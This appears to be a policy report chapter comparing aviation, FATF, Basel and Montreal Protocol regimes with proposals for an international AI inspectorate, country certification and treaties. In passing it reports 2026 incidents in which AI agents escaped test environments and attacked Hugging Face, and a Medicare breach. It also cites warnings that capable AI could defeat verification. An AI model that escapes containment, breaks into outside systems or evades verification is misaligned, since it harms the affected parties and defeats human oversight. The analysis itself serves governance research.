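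Each government used its control of its own airspace to ground the aircraft, without an order from any international body. By 18 March all 387 were out of service. The grounding led to about $20 billion in direct costs for Boeing. By comparison, Boeing paid $12 million in a 2015 settlement that closed 13 FAA investigations, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In 2021 the company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a US criminal charge, including $500 million for the victims' families.

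The FAA let the aircraft fly again after 20 months. European regulators waited two months longer, after their own review and test flights. In July 2026 the FAA let Boeing resume declaring every new 737 MAX and 787 fit to fly, as Funk reported in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (2026). That decision concerns the final check on each finished aircraft, and the agency has kept more of the design review for itself. When it approved a smaller version, the MAX-7, in August, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and other safety-critical areas.

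On the five questions, ICAO's rules bind states, which must disclose where their own rules differ from ICAO's and open their oversight systems to auditors. ICAO checks governments, and governments check companies. Foreign regulators judge whether that oversight is good enough, and a breach can cost an airline its routes or a manufacturer its customers. The system works because airlines need foreign airports, regulators share a detailed standard, and a crash is almost impossible to hide. Most airlines also had other aircraft to fly in 2019, which helped.

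### The Financial Action Task Force

The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering, and its work later expanded to cover terrorist financing. Its members are 38 countries and territories, the European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council. The FATF has no treaty, and its 40 recommendations are soft law. Under them, for example, governments should make banks identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. More than 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow the recommendations, most through regional bodies linked to the FATF.

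Assessors from other countries compare each government's laws with the FATF's 40 recommendations. Because a country can pass a good law and never use it, they also judge how well its system achieves 11 goals, such as convicting money launderers and confiscating their profits. The assessors visit the country, interview officials and bankers, and write a report, which the members discuss and the FATF publishes.

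A country that does badly normally gets a year to improve. If it makes too little progress, the FATF agrees an action plan with its government and adds it to the grey list, a public list of countries under increased monitoring. To get off the list, the government must complete the plan and let a team visit to confirm the results. A few countries, such as Iran and North Korea, are on a black list, and the FATF calls on all other governments to take measures against them. It does not call for special measures against grey-listed countries, but banks also read the list and may charge customers there more or drop them.

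In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated the effect of grey-listing on capital inflows, using data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Listed countries often have other problems that put off investors, such as weak growth or political unrest, so Kida and Paetzold used a machine-learning method to select, from a large set of variables, the ones that best predicted listing or capital flows, and adjusted for those. They found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country was on the list, or $3.8 billion for a country with a GDP of $50 billion.

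This effect is surprisingly large for a list with no formal penalty. The method can adjust only for problems that appear in the data, so some of the fall may have other causes. In 2016, Matthew Collin and colleagues instead used records from SWIFT, the network that banks use to send payment messages. They found that grey-listed countries received up to 7–10% fewer cross-border payments, with no change in the number they sent. Both results suggest that listing harms countries, though they measure different things.

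### How the Basel standards become law

The rules on how much capital banks must hold come from a similar club. Central bankers from rich countries created the Basel Committee at the end of 1974, after the failure of the German bank Herstatt left foreign banks unpaid. Its members now come from 28 jurisdictions, and its decisions have no legal force. Its 1988 standard required international banks to hold capital, mostly shareholders' money that can absorb losses, equal to at least 8% of their assets after weighting them for risk. A bank with €100 billion in loans that count at half their value would need €4 billion of capital. Later versions of the standard are far more complicated.

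Each member puts the standard into its own law. In the EU, the Parliament and national governments pass a regulation. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies write rules under powers given by Congress. National supervisors then inspect the banks and can restrict or close them. The committee grades how closely each member's rules match the standard. In 2014 it gave the EU the second-lowest of four grades, "materially non-compliant", but the EU faced no penalty.

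Access to financial centres has done more than grades to spread the rules. In 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on common capital rules. Japan's banks were expanding abroad and risked losing access to New York and London, which helped persuade Japan to accept a common standard the next year. Since 1991, US law has generally required a foreign bank that wants an American branch to have adequate supervision at home. This pressure works poorly on the United States, the largest market. The EU and Britain postponed part of the latest Basel rules to January 2027, largely because the United States had not adopted its own version and they did not want their banks to face stricter rules than American banks.

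### The objection to small clubs

About 160 governments follow FATF rules without being members. Regional bodies give them some representation, but a poor country cannot realistically refuse rules it had little part in writing, because its banks need correspondent banks in New York or London. When the FATF published its first list of uncooperative countries and territories in 2000, none of the 15 was a member, and many were small islands. Compliance can also hurt innocent people. Banks have closed the accounts of charities and of companies that migrants use to send money home, because checking these customers costs more than their accounts bring in.

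The FATF is easier on its large members. In 2016 it gave the United States the lowest rating for its rules on identifying the real owners of companies, but it has never listed the country. Other members, including Iceland, Turkey and South Africa, have been on the grey list, but it is harder to imagine the FATF listing the country whose currency the world's banks depend on. In 2024 it changed its criteria to focus on richer countries and larger financial sectors and to give the poorest countries more time, which answers part of the criticism. An AI club that included the United States and China would probably have the same difficulty judging either of them.

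The FATF and the Basel Committee bind companies only through national law. For the FATF, governments disclose their laws and results, foreign assessors check them, the members judge, and a listed country loses investment. The Basel Committee also checks and grades its members, but the consequences depend on supervisors and markets. This was possible because banks cannot do without foreign partners and the standards are specific enough for an outsider to assess. Visible failures were less important. Successful money laundering stays hidden, so the FATF judges whether a country's controls work instead of waiting for a scandal.

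### The Montreal Protocol

The ozone layer protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap gases once common in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, destroy it. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned of the danger in 1974, and British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica in 1985. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and it took effect in 1989. At first it required rich countries to halve their CFC production and consumption by the end of the century. Amendments turned this into an almost complete ban from 1996.

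The protocol limits each country's production and consumption, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. It weights each gas by how much ozone it destroys. Suppose a country makes 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11, which has a weight of 1, and 500 tonnes of CFC-115, which has a weight of 0.6. Its production is 1,300 weighted tonnes. If it also imports 200 tonnes of CFC-11 and exports 300, its consumption is 1,200. Each government divides its country's allowed amount among companies, usually through licences and quotas.

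Such a limit gives companies a reason to move to a country outside the treaty. The protocol therefore banned members from importing CFCs from non-members starting in 1990, and from exporting CFCs to them starting in 1993. It extended the ban to products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-member could avoid the ban only by showing that it complied with the limits. South Korea, which had growing car and electronics industries, joined in 1992, partly to protect its exports.

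Bringing in the largest developing countries took money as well as trade pressure. China and India could supply their own huge markets, and they argued that rich countries had caused the damage. In 1990 governments created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund's budget for 2024 to 2026 was $965 million, and its committee has seven seats for rich countries and seven for developing countries. Developing countries also got about ten more years to meet most of the limits.

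The ozone treaty treats non-compliance mildly at first. A committee of ten governments examines each case, and a country can report itself. The members then agree on a timetable and often on financial help, and can suspend a country's treaty rights, including the right to trade in ozone-depleting chemicals. In 1995 Russia admitted that it would miss the 1996 deadline. The members restricted its exports of the chemicals, donors paid to close its factories, and Russia stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000. A fine would not have given Russia the money to convert its plants, though critics could say the help rewarded a breach.

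The protocol has no inspectors like those who visit chemical weapons plants, but scientists can detect breaches by measuring gases in the air, although one breach took several years to uncover. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen since about 2012, even though countries had reported almost no production since 2010. Using stations in South Korea and Japan, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced about half of the increase to eastern China. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese foam factories that admitted using the gas. China's government closed illegal plants, and emissions fell sharply by 2019.

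Few environmental treaties have had results as good as the Montreal Protocol's. Countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls. According to the UN-backed scientific assessment of 2022, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world and by around 2066 over Antarctica.

The structure of the industry made agreement easier. A few companies produced most CFCs, and the American firm DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply. CFCs provided only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and it had the laboratories to develop replacements. DuPont resisted regulation for years, then supported international limits in 1986. It expected American restrictions anyway, and a treaty would subject its foreign competitors to similar rules and create a market for its new products. Some replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments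 amended the protocol to reduce those too.

The Montreal Protocol binds states, which report their production and trade of ozone-depleting chemicals every year and impose the limits on companies. Governments check their own industries, and scientists measure the total amount of these chemicals in the atmosphere. The member states judge breaches together and usually respond with a compliance plan and assistance, backed by the threat of losing trade. The agreement was possible because substitutes were available, poorer countries received money, and scientists could measure the harm. The United States also wanted the treaty, so the trade ban had a large market behind it from the start.

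### Which conditions hold for AI

Leading American developers want foreign customers, so, like Boeing, they have reason to fear exclusion from a large market. But a ban is harder to enforce on a model that can be downloaded from abroad unnoticed than on aircraft, which have to land, or CFCs, which have to pass through customs. A market ban would therefore work best on companies that sell access to models on their own servers, since regulators can order local businesses to stop buying from them.

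Aviation and banking had technical standards that a foreign regulator could apply. For frontier AI, governments have not yet agreed on the risk thresholds they promised in Seoul. The Basel Committee's history suggests they do not need to wait for a perfect measure. Its original 8% capital rule was crude, but supervisors could check it and improve it later. A duty to report break-ins within a fixed number of days would be easier to define than a dangerous level of capability. A regulator could make such reporting a condition of sale, even for incidents that happen during internal tests.

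AI failures are much less visible than plane crashes, and in this respect are more like money laundering. Even OpenAI took about two months to notice the Medicare breach. Outside assessors would therefore have to examine whether a government can find out what its AI developers are doing. Proposals to certify countries for AI start from a similar idea.

A country can ban one company's model and buy a competitor's, much as airlines flew other aircraft after regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, so punishing a single developer need not be very expensive. Restricting every model above a certain capability would be far more expensive. DuPont could sell another refrigerant in place of CFCs, but no developer can yet offer a model that is just as capable and demonstrably safe. Until one can, governments will find it easier to exclude a company that hides an incident than to agree on a limit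 for the whole industry.

The United States also helped to build all three regimes, whereas it opposes global rules for AI. Other countries can act first against an American product. Fiji and Mongolia grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the United States did, and Washington did not punish them, probably because governments treat air safety as a technical matter and because so many of them acted together. A small country that banned an American AI model on its own could not count on the same reaction.

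## Proposals for an international AI body

Governments, campaigners and researchers have proposed several kinds of international body that could check frontier developers. In the most prominent request, on 21 September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to consider creating one, but left its design open. Researchers have offered more detailed plans for an inspectorate, a system for certifying countries, and a treaty with the power to pause development.

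### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, started the Call. It had 22 signatories at its launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Anthony Albanese of Australia also signed, two days before he disclosed the Medicare breach.

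The text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the President of the Republic of Finland, makes three demands:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
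- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The last idea is new among the requests that heads of government have made jointly. States would meet once a model became able to do something dangerous, without waiting for a disaster. This would require an agreed threshold, a test that shows when a model has crossed it, and somebody with a duty to report the result. Governments have not agreed on the thresholds they promised in Seoul, and no country has a duty to tell the others what its developers' tests show. "Enable verification" could also mean anything from publishing test methods to sending inspectors.

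The first demand, testing before release, also has a gap. It would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face, because the attack happened during testing. A declaration cannot make such testing mandatory, but the signatories could do so in their own countries, as the EU already has for models sold there.

By the next day the list had grown to 21 countries, but it did not include the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Call therefore came mostly from countries that use frontier models, and the two governments with the most power over developers did not join. On 22 September President Trump told the General Assembly that his government rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards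 at UN General Assembly* (2026).

Britain and France have since moved a little closer. The Paris Call of November, published by the Élysée, lists the September text among the efforts that prepared the ground for cooperation. Britain signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), which includes work on international governance. Neither document creates an institution.

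### Red lines by the end of 2026

A year earlier, CeSIA and another nonprofit, The Future Society, had launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Its text, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, urges governments to reach a political agreement by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross, with robust enforcement. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. Z.ai, the Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu AI, has also signed. Individuals' signatures do not commit their employers.

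The campaign gives examples of two kinds of red lines, though it does not endorse a particular list. Some concern what people do with AI, such as letting it decide to launch nuclear weapons or using it for mass surveillance. Others concern what a system can do, such as copying itself without human authorisation or continuing to run when people have lost control and want to shut it down. A court could judge the first kind much as it judges other conduct, but the second kind needs a reliable test.

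The organisers hoped that governments would endorse initial red lines in New Delhi in February 2026 and that the Geneva Dialogue would produce a clear list in July, but neither happened. They also wanted a General Assembly resolution or a ministerial statement to open negotiations by the end of the year. In September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for common safety limits and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026). But the Paris Call set no shared limits, as Stanciuc noted, and in Bridgetown Guterres was still asking governments to start talks on a risk framework. With less than four weeks left, the campaign will almost certainly miss its deadline.

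A few of the lines already exist separately. The United States and China agreed in 2024 to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, and the EU has banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material since 2 December 2026. The organisers report that the same six areas of risk, including loss of control and cyberattacks, came up at every workshop they held. This suggests governments could agree on a list of subjects fairly quickly, but it is much weaker evidence that they could agree on the limits themselves.

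### An inspectorate modelled on the IAEA

The Red Lines campaign wants an independent body to check AI systems and names the IAEA as a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several similar plans, including a proposal by the campaign group PauseAI for an international AI safety agency.

Most of these plans begin with a computing threshold. States would have to declare large data centres and training runs, and a developer that wanted to train a model above the threshold would have to satisfy inspectors, who would test the model, examine how well the company protects its weights, and interview staff about how it manages risk. IAEA experts already visit nuclear plants to interview staff and find out whether they take safety seriously.

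The proposed thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. Some proposals add a second threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory could train models. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would also ban any training run above 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so Bilge's limit would outlaw every model that the law covers. A government might have accepted such a ceiling when few companies could reach it, but would now have to take products away from the companies and people who use them.

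Proposals differ on who should bear the burden of proof. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil argue that developers should provide positive evidence that their models are safe, as companies do in other dangerous industries, though they accept that nobody can yet fully explain how a model reaches its conclusions. Luca Righetti assumes that officials will have to show that a model is dangerous. He therefore wants tests that would convince a sceptic, such as a controlled trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a biological weapon, since answering biology questions well does not show that it can.

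Whether the developer or the inspectors bear the burden of proof would decide many cases, because safety tests are inconclusive. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a model as safe. After an inconclusive test, the developer could go ahead only if the burden of proof lay with the inspectors.

An international AI inspectorate would bind states directly and companies through national laws. Enforcement would be its weakest point, because if its reports went to the Security Council, as the IAEA's do, a permanent member that hosts frontier AI companies could veto action against itself. An AI treaty would therefore need penalties that take effect without the Council's approval, such as an automatic halt to sales of advanced chips to the country concerned.

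### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify governments rather than companies or individual models. It would examine whether a country's rules for civilian AI meet international standards. According to GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a country could fail because its rules are too lax or because it does not enforce them. The design borrows from aviation audits and the Financial Action Task Force's assessments of financial rules.

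Under the plan in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, states could penalise uncertified countries by banning imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from those countries. According to Scholefield and colleagues, a country would also have to restrict its trade in AI products with uncertified states to get its own certificate. Each new member would therefore shrink the market open to uncertified countries, as happened to non-members under the Montreal Protocol.

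Certification would suit a problem exposed in 2026, which is that governments rely on companies to report incidents during internal tests. The body could ask a government how it would find out about such an incident, and refuse a certificate if it would have to wait for the company to report it. The body could do this without seeing a model's weights. But national regulators would still do all the checking of companies, and the Boeing 737 MAX showed how much an approved regulator can miss.

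Customs officers would struggle to enforce the import ban. They can check whether a refrigerator contains CFCs, but they can't tell by inspecting a car which AI model helped design its brakes. If the ban covered every product made with the help of AI, it could soon apply to most of world trade. A workable version would probably cover only direct sales of models and of services built on them. Even that would be disruptive if the uncertified country were the United States, because the other members would have to give up many of the models their businesses rely on.

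### A treaty that waits for the United States and China

A treaty can also be written to take effect only once the countries that matter have joined. This helps reassure a government that is willing to accept limits but afraid of being the only one. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change could take effect only after 55 countries had joined, including rich ones responsible for at least 55% of rich countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States refused to join, and the protocol took effect only in 2005, after Russia ratified it.

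An AI treaty could base its membership threshold on computing power. According to the Scientific Panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the largest known clusters, China has 15% and all other countries have 10%. A treaty that required countries with 90% of the total to join would need both the United States and China, because the remaining countries have only 85% without China and 25% without the United States. These shares would change as countries built more data centres, so negotiators might prefer to name the two countries in the treaty.

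If a treaty can take effect only after certain named countries ratify it, any of them can block it by doing nothing. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 listed countries. Thirty years later it is not in force, because nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, never ratified it or withdrew their ratification. Its preparatory organisation has nevertheless built about 300 monitoring stations, which detected all six North Korean nuclear tests. Governments could likewise develop and test AI inspections while waiting for a treaty to take effect.

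Scholefield and colleagues propose a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty", which places conditions on AI development rather than on membership. A company could train a model above a computing threshold only under strict oversight. National AI safety institutes would audit its models, security and management, and could order it to pause if the risks were unacceptable. If the treaty also took effect only once both host states had joined, it would be the strongest of the three designs and the hardest to achieve.

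| | Inspectorate | Certification of countries | Treaty with a waiting rule and power to pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Member states, which must legislate for developers | States that want a certificate | Nobody at first; then all members, including the United States and China |
| What must they disclose? | Large data centres, training runs and test results | Their laws and how they enforce them | Models, security and management practices |
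| Who checks? | International inspectors | The certifying body checks governments, which check companies | A network of national institutes |
| Who judges? | A board of member states | The certifying body | The institutes |
| What follows a breach? | A report to members, and any penalty agreed in advance | Loss of the certificate and of trade | An order to pause development |

### Why inspectors might count chips

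Inspectors can count the chips used to train an AI model, although they cannot weigh the model itself as they would plutonium. Scholefield and colleagues quote earlier research that calls computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning that outsiders can find it, suppliers can refuse to sell it, and both can measure it. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. The sales records of a few companies could therefore show where a large share of new chips went. These records will become less complete as China builds its own supply chain.

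Suppose a treaty covers models that take 10²⁶ operations to train, and a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Training would take about 2.9 million chip-days, so a company with 30,000 chips would need all of them for about 96 days. The chips, cooling and other equipment would draw roughly 40 megawatts, about as much as 35,000 American homes. An electricity company would notice a customer of that size, and inspectors could ask what the customer was doing.

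The same arithmetic sets an upper limit on how much computing a company could have done. In a full year, 30,000 such chips could do about 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations, enough for nearly four of these training runs. If the company declares one run and says that the chips spent the other nine months answering customers' questions, inspectors need records or monitoring devices to check that claim, because a chip count doesn't show how the chips were used.

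### What the count would miss

**Efficiency gains** would make a fixed threshold useless within a few years. If better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given result every year, after three years the example would need only 3,750 chips for the same 96 days. Governments would have to keep lowering the threshold and would end up monitoring universities and ordinary businesses. Miotti and Wasil suggest a review at least once a year. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler would review thresholds as often as every couple of months, which is too frequent for any treaty conference.

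The threshold also depends on which uses of computing power it includes. Developers now improve models a great deal after the main training run, and let them use more computing power when they answer. Researchers disagree about whether to include the computing power used at either stage.

Dispersed training would divide the work among several sites. Ten sites with 3,000 chips each would be less conspicuous than one with 30,000, but sending data between them takes time and money. The total number of chips would not fall, so a register of chip sales would be more useful for detecting dispersed training than a search for large buildings.

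The most serious gap in computing limits is that model weights can be copied. Anyone who steals a finished model or downloads an open one avoids the 2.9 million chip-days of training. Computing limits would therefore have to come with rules on protecting weights, and they would not affect models that are already public.

**Older chips** are a problem because companies began buying them years before a register would start, and nobody has a complete list of where they are. Using chips a quarter as fast would raise the number needed in the example to 120,000 and make the electricity bill much larger, so slow chips are a poor way to train a frontier model in secret, though they become more practical as algorithms improve.

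Monitoring computing power can therefore probably detect the largest training runs today and give governments early notice of who is about to build a more capable model. It seems much less promising as a permanent limit on what anyone can build. It would also have been of little direct use in the summer of 2026, because governments already knew that OpenAI and Anthropic had large data centres but lacked information about the agents' behaviour.

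### Research on verification

Researchers have started to work out how one country could check another's AI industry without having to trust it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of verification, so that cheating missed by one might still be caught by another. The layers include security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and people, such as protected whistle-blowers. Much of the equipment does not yet exist in a form that rival governments would trust.

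A mathematical technique called a zero-knowledge proof could let a company prove that it ran an agreed test without revealing the model's weights. The versions that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers would still reveal the model's architecture, the overall design that developers often guard closely. The technique is promising but would not satisfy a company worried about secrecy today.

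*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists the verification methods that need early research to be ready in time. It also warns that very capable AI might defeat verification, and that a system able to resist it may be very difficult to build. The 2026 break-ins make this more than a theoretical worry, because agents had already escaped environments their own developers built to contain them.

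Research from China has also become more specific. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written mostly by Chinese institutions, argued for a system centred on the UN and criticised export controls as zero-sum thinking. The organisation's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommended coordinated verification, so that others can check and compare safety commitments over time. Its contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and MiniMax, and from SaferAI in France. The report gives diplomats a text that experts from several countries have already accepted, though it does not represent the Chinese government's position.

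Distrust between the United States and China may be harder to overcome than the engineering problems. Some of the research on chips that can report their own use began as a way to enforce American export controls. The Chinese government has reason to suspect a monitoring device designed by an American company, and the American government would have reason to suspect a Chinese one. The two governments would have to build the devices together, or at least take them apart together.

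### Objections

The concern about concentrated power applies most strongly to proposals for a single international laboratory. If only one institution could train the most capable models, whoever controlled it would have no rival, and nobody outside it could act as a critic when it made mistakes. Supporters answer, correctly, that a few companies and two governments already hold most of this power, but that justifies monitoring them rather than merging them. An inspectorate that owns no models is far less dangerous. The IAEA and the OPCW have never come close to controlling the industries they inspect, and their usual problem has been too little power.

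Developers also have good reason to worry that inspections would expose their secrets. A chemical recipe is valuable, but a stolen frontier model could be worth billions and fit on a small storage device. Inspectors could work on the company's own computers, as evaluators from METR did at OpenAI, and take away only the results. Scholefield and colleagues report another suggestion, that only the institute in a developer's own country would do the most intrusive tests and the others would accept its findings. This would protect secrets well, but it would restore the dependence on the host state that an international body is supposed to correct. Letting one or two foreign experts observe the tests would be a reasonable compromise, but no government with a leading developer has offered it.

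The nuclear and chemical inspectorates took over a decade to create, and a frontier model is out of date within a year, which supports critics who say an international AI body would take too long to set up. Some researchers conclude that governments should set aside a treaty for now and strengthen the summits, standards bodies and safety institutes they already have. Others propose a framework convention, in which states first agree on general duties and add detailed protocols later. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos suggest listing the protocols and their deadlines at the start, so that states do not stop at the general duties. The convention on nuclear accidents took only five months, so a narrow first protocol on incident reporting seems possible even if an inspectorate is many years away.

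Supporters have the weakest answer to the objection that a country that stays out could attract developers and pull ahead of those that accept limits. Certification and waiting rules are both meant to prevent this. Trade pressure would probably work against a small state that offered itself as a refuge, but it is much less likely to work against the United States. Members of the ozone treaty could threaten outsiders because the largest market was inside it, while members of an AI body without the United States would be threatening to boycott their own main supplier. The Red Lines campaign points out that middle powers produced the ban on landmines without the countries that have the largest armies. But those countries are still not bound by it, and an agreement that left out both host states would bind almost no frontier developer directly.

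Rules that reward countries for regulating well can penalize poor countries that lack the money to do so. In the World Internet Conference's 2026 assessment of 24 countries, fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, so at least 17 would fail if a certificate required such arrangements. Most governments have no frontier developer to supervise, so a fair scheme could require certificates only from countries where companies train models above the threshold. The others would need a vote on the standards, as well as money for their own evaluators, like the help that developing countries received under the Montreal Protocol. The Call for Control asks for access to expertise in every region, but nobody has yet promised to pay for it.
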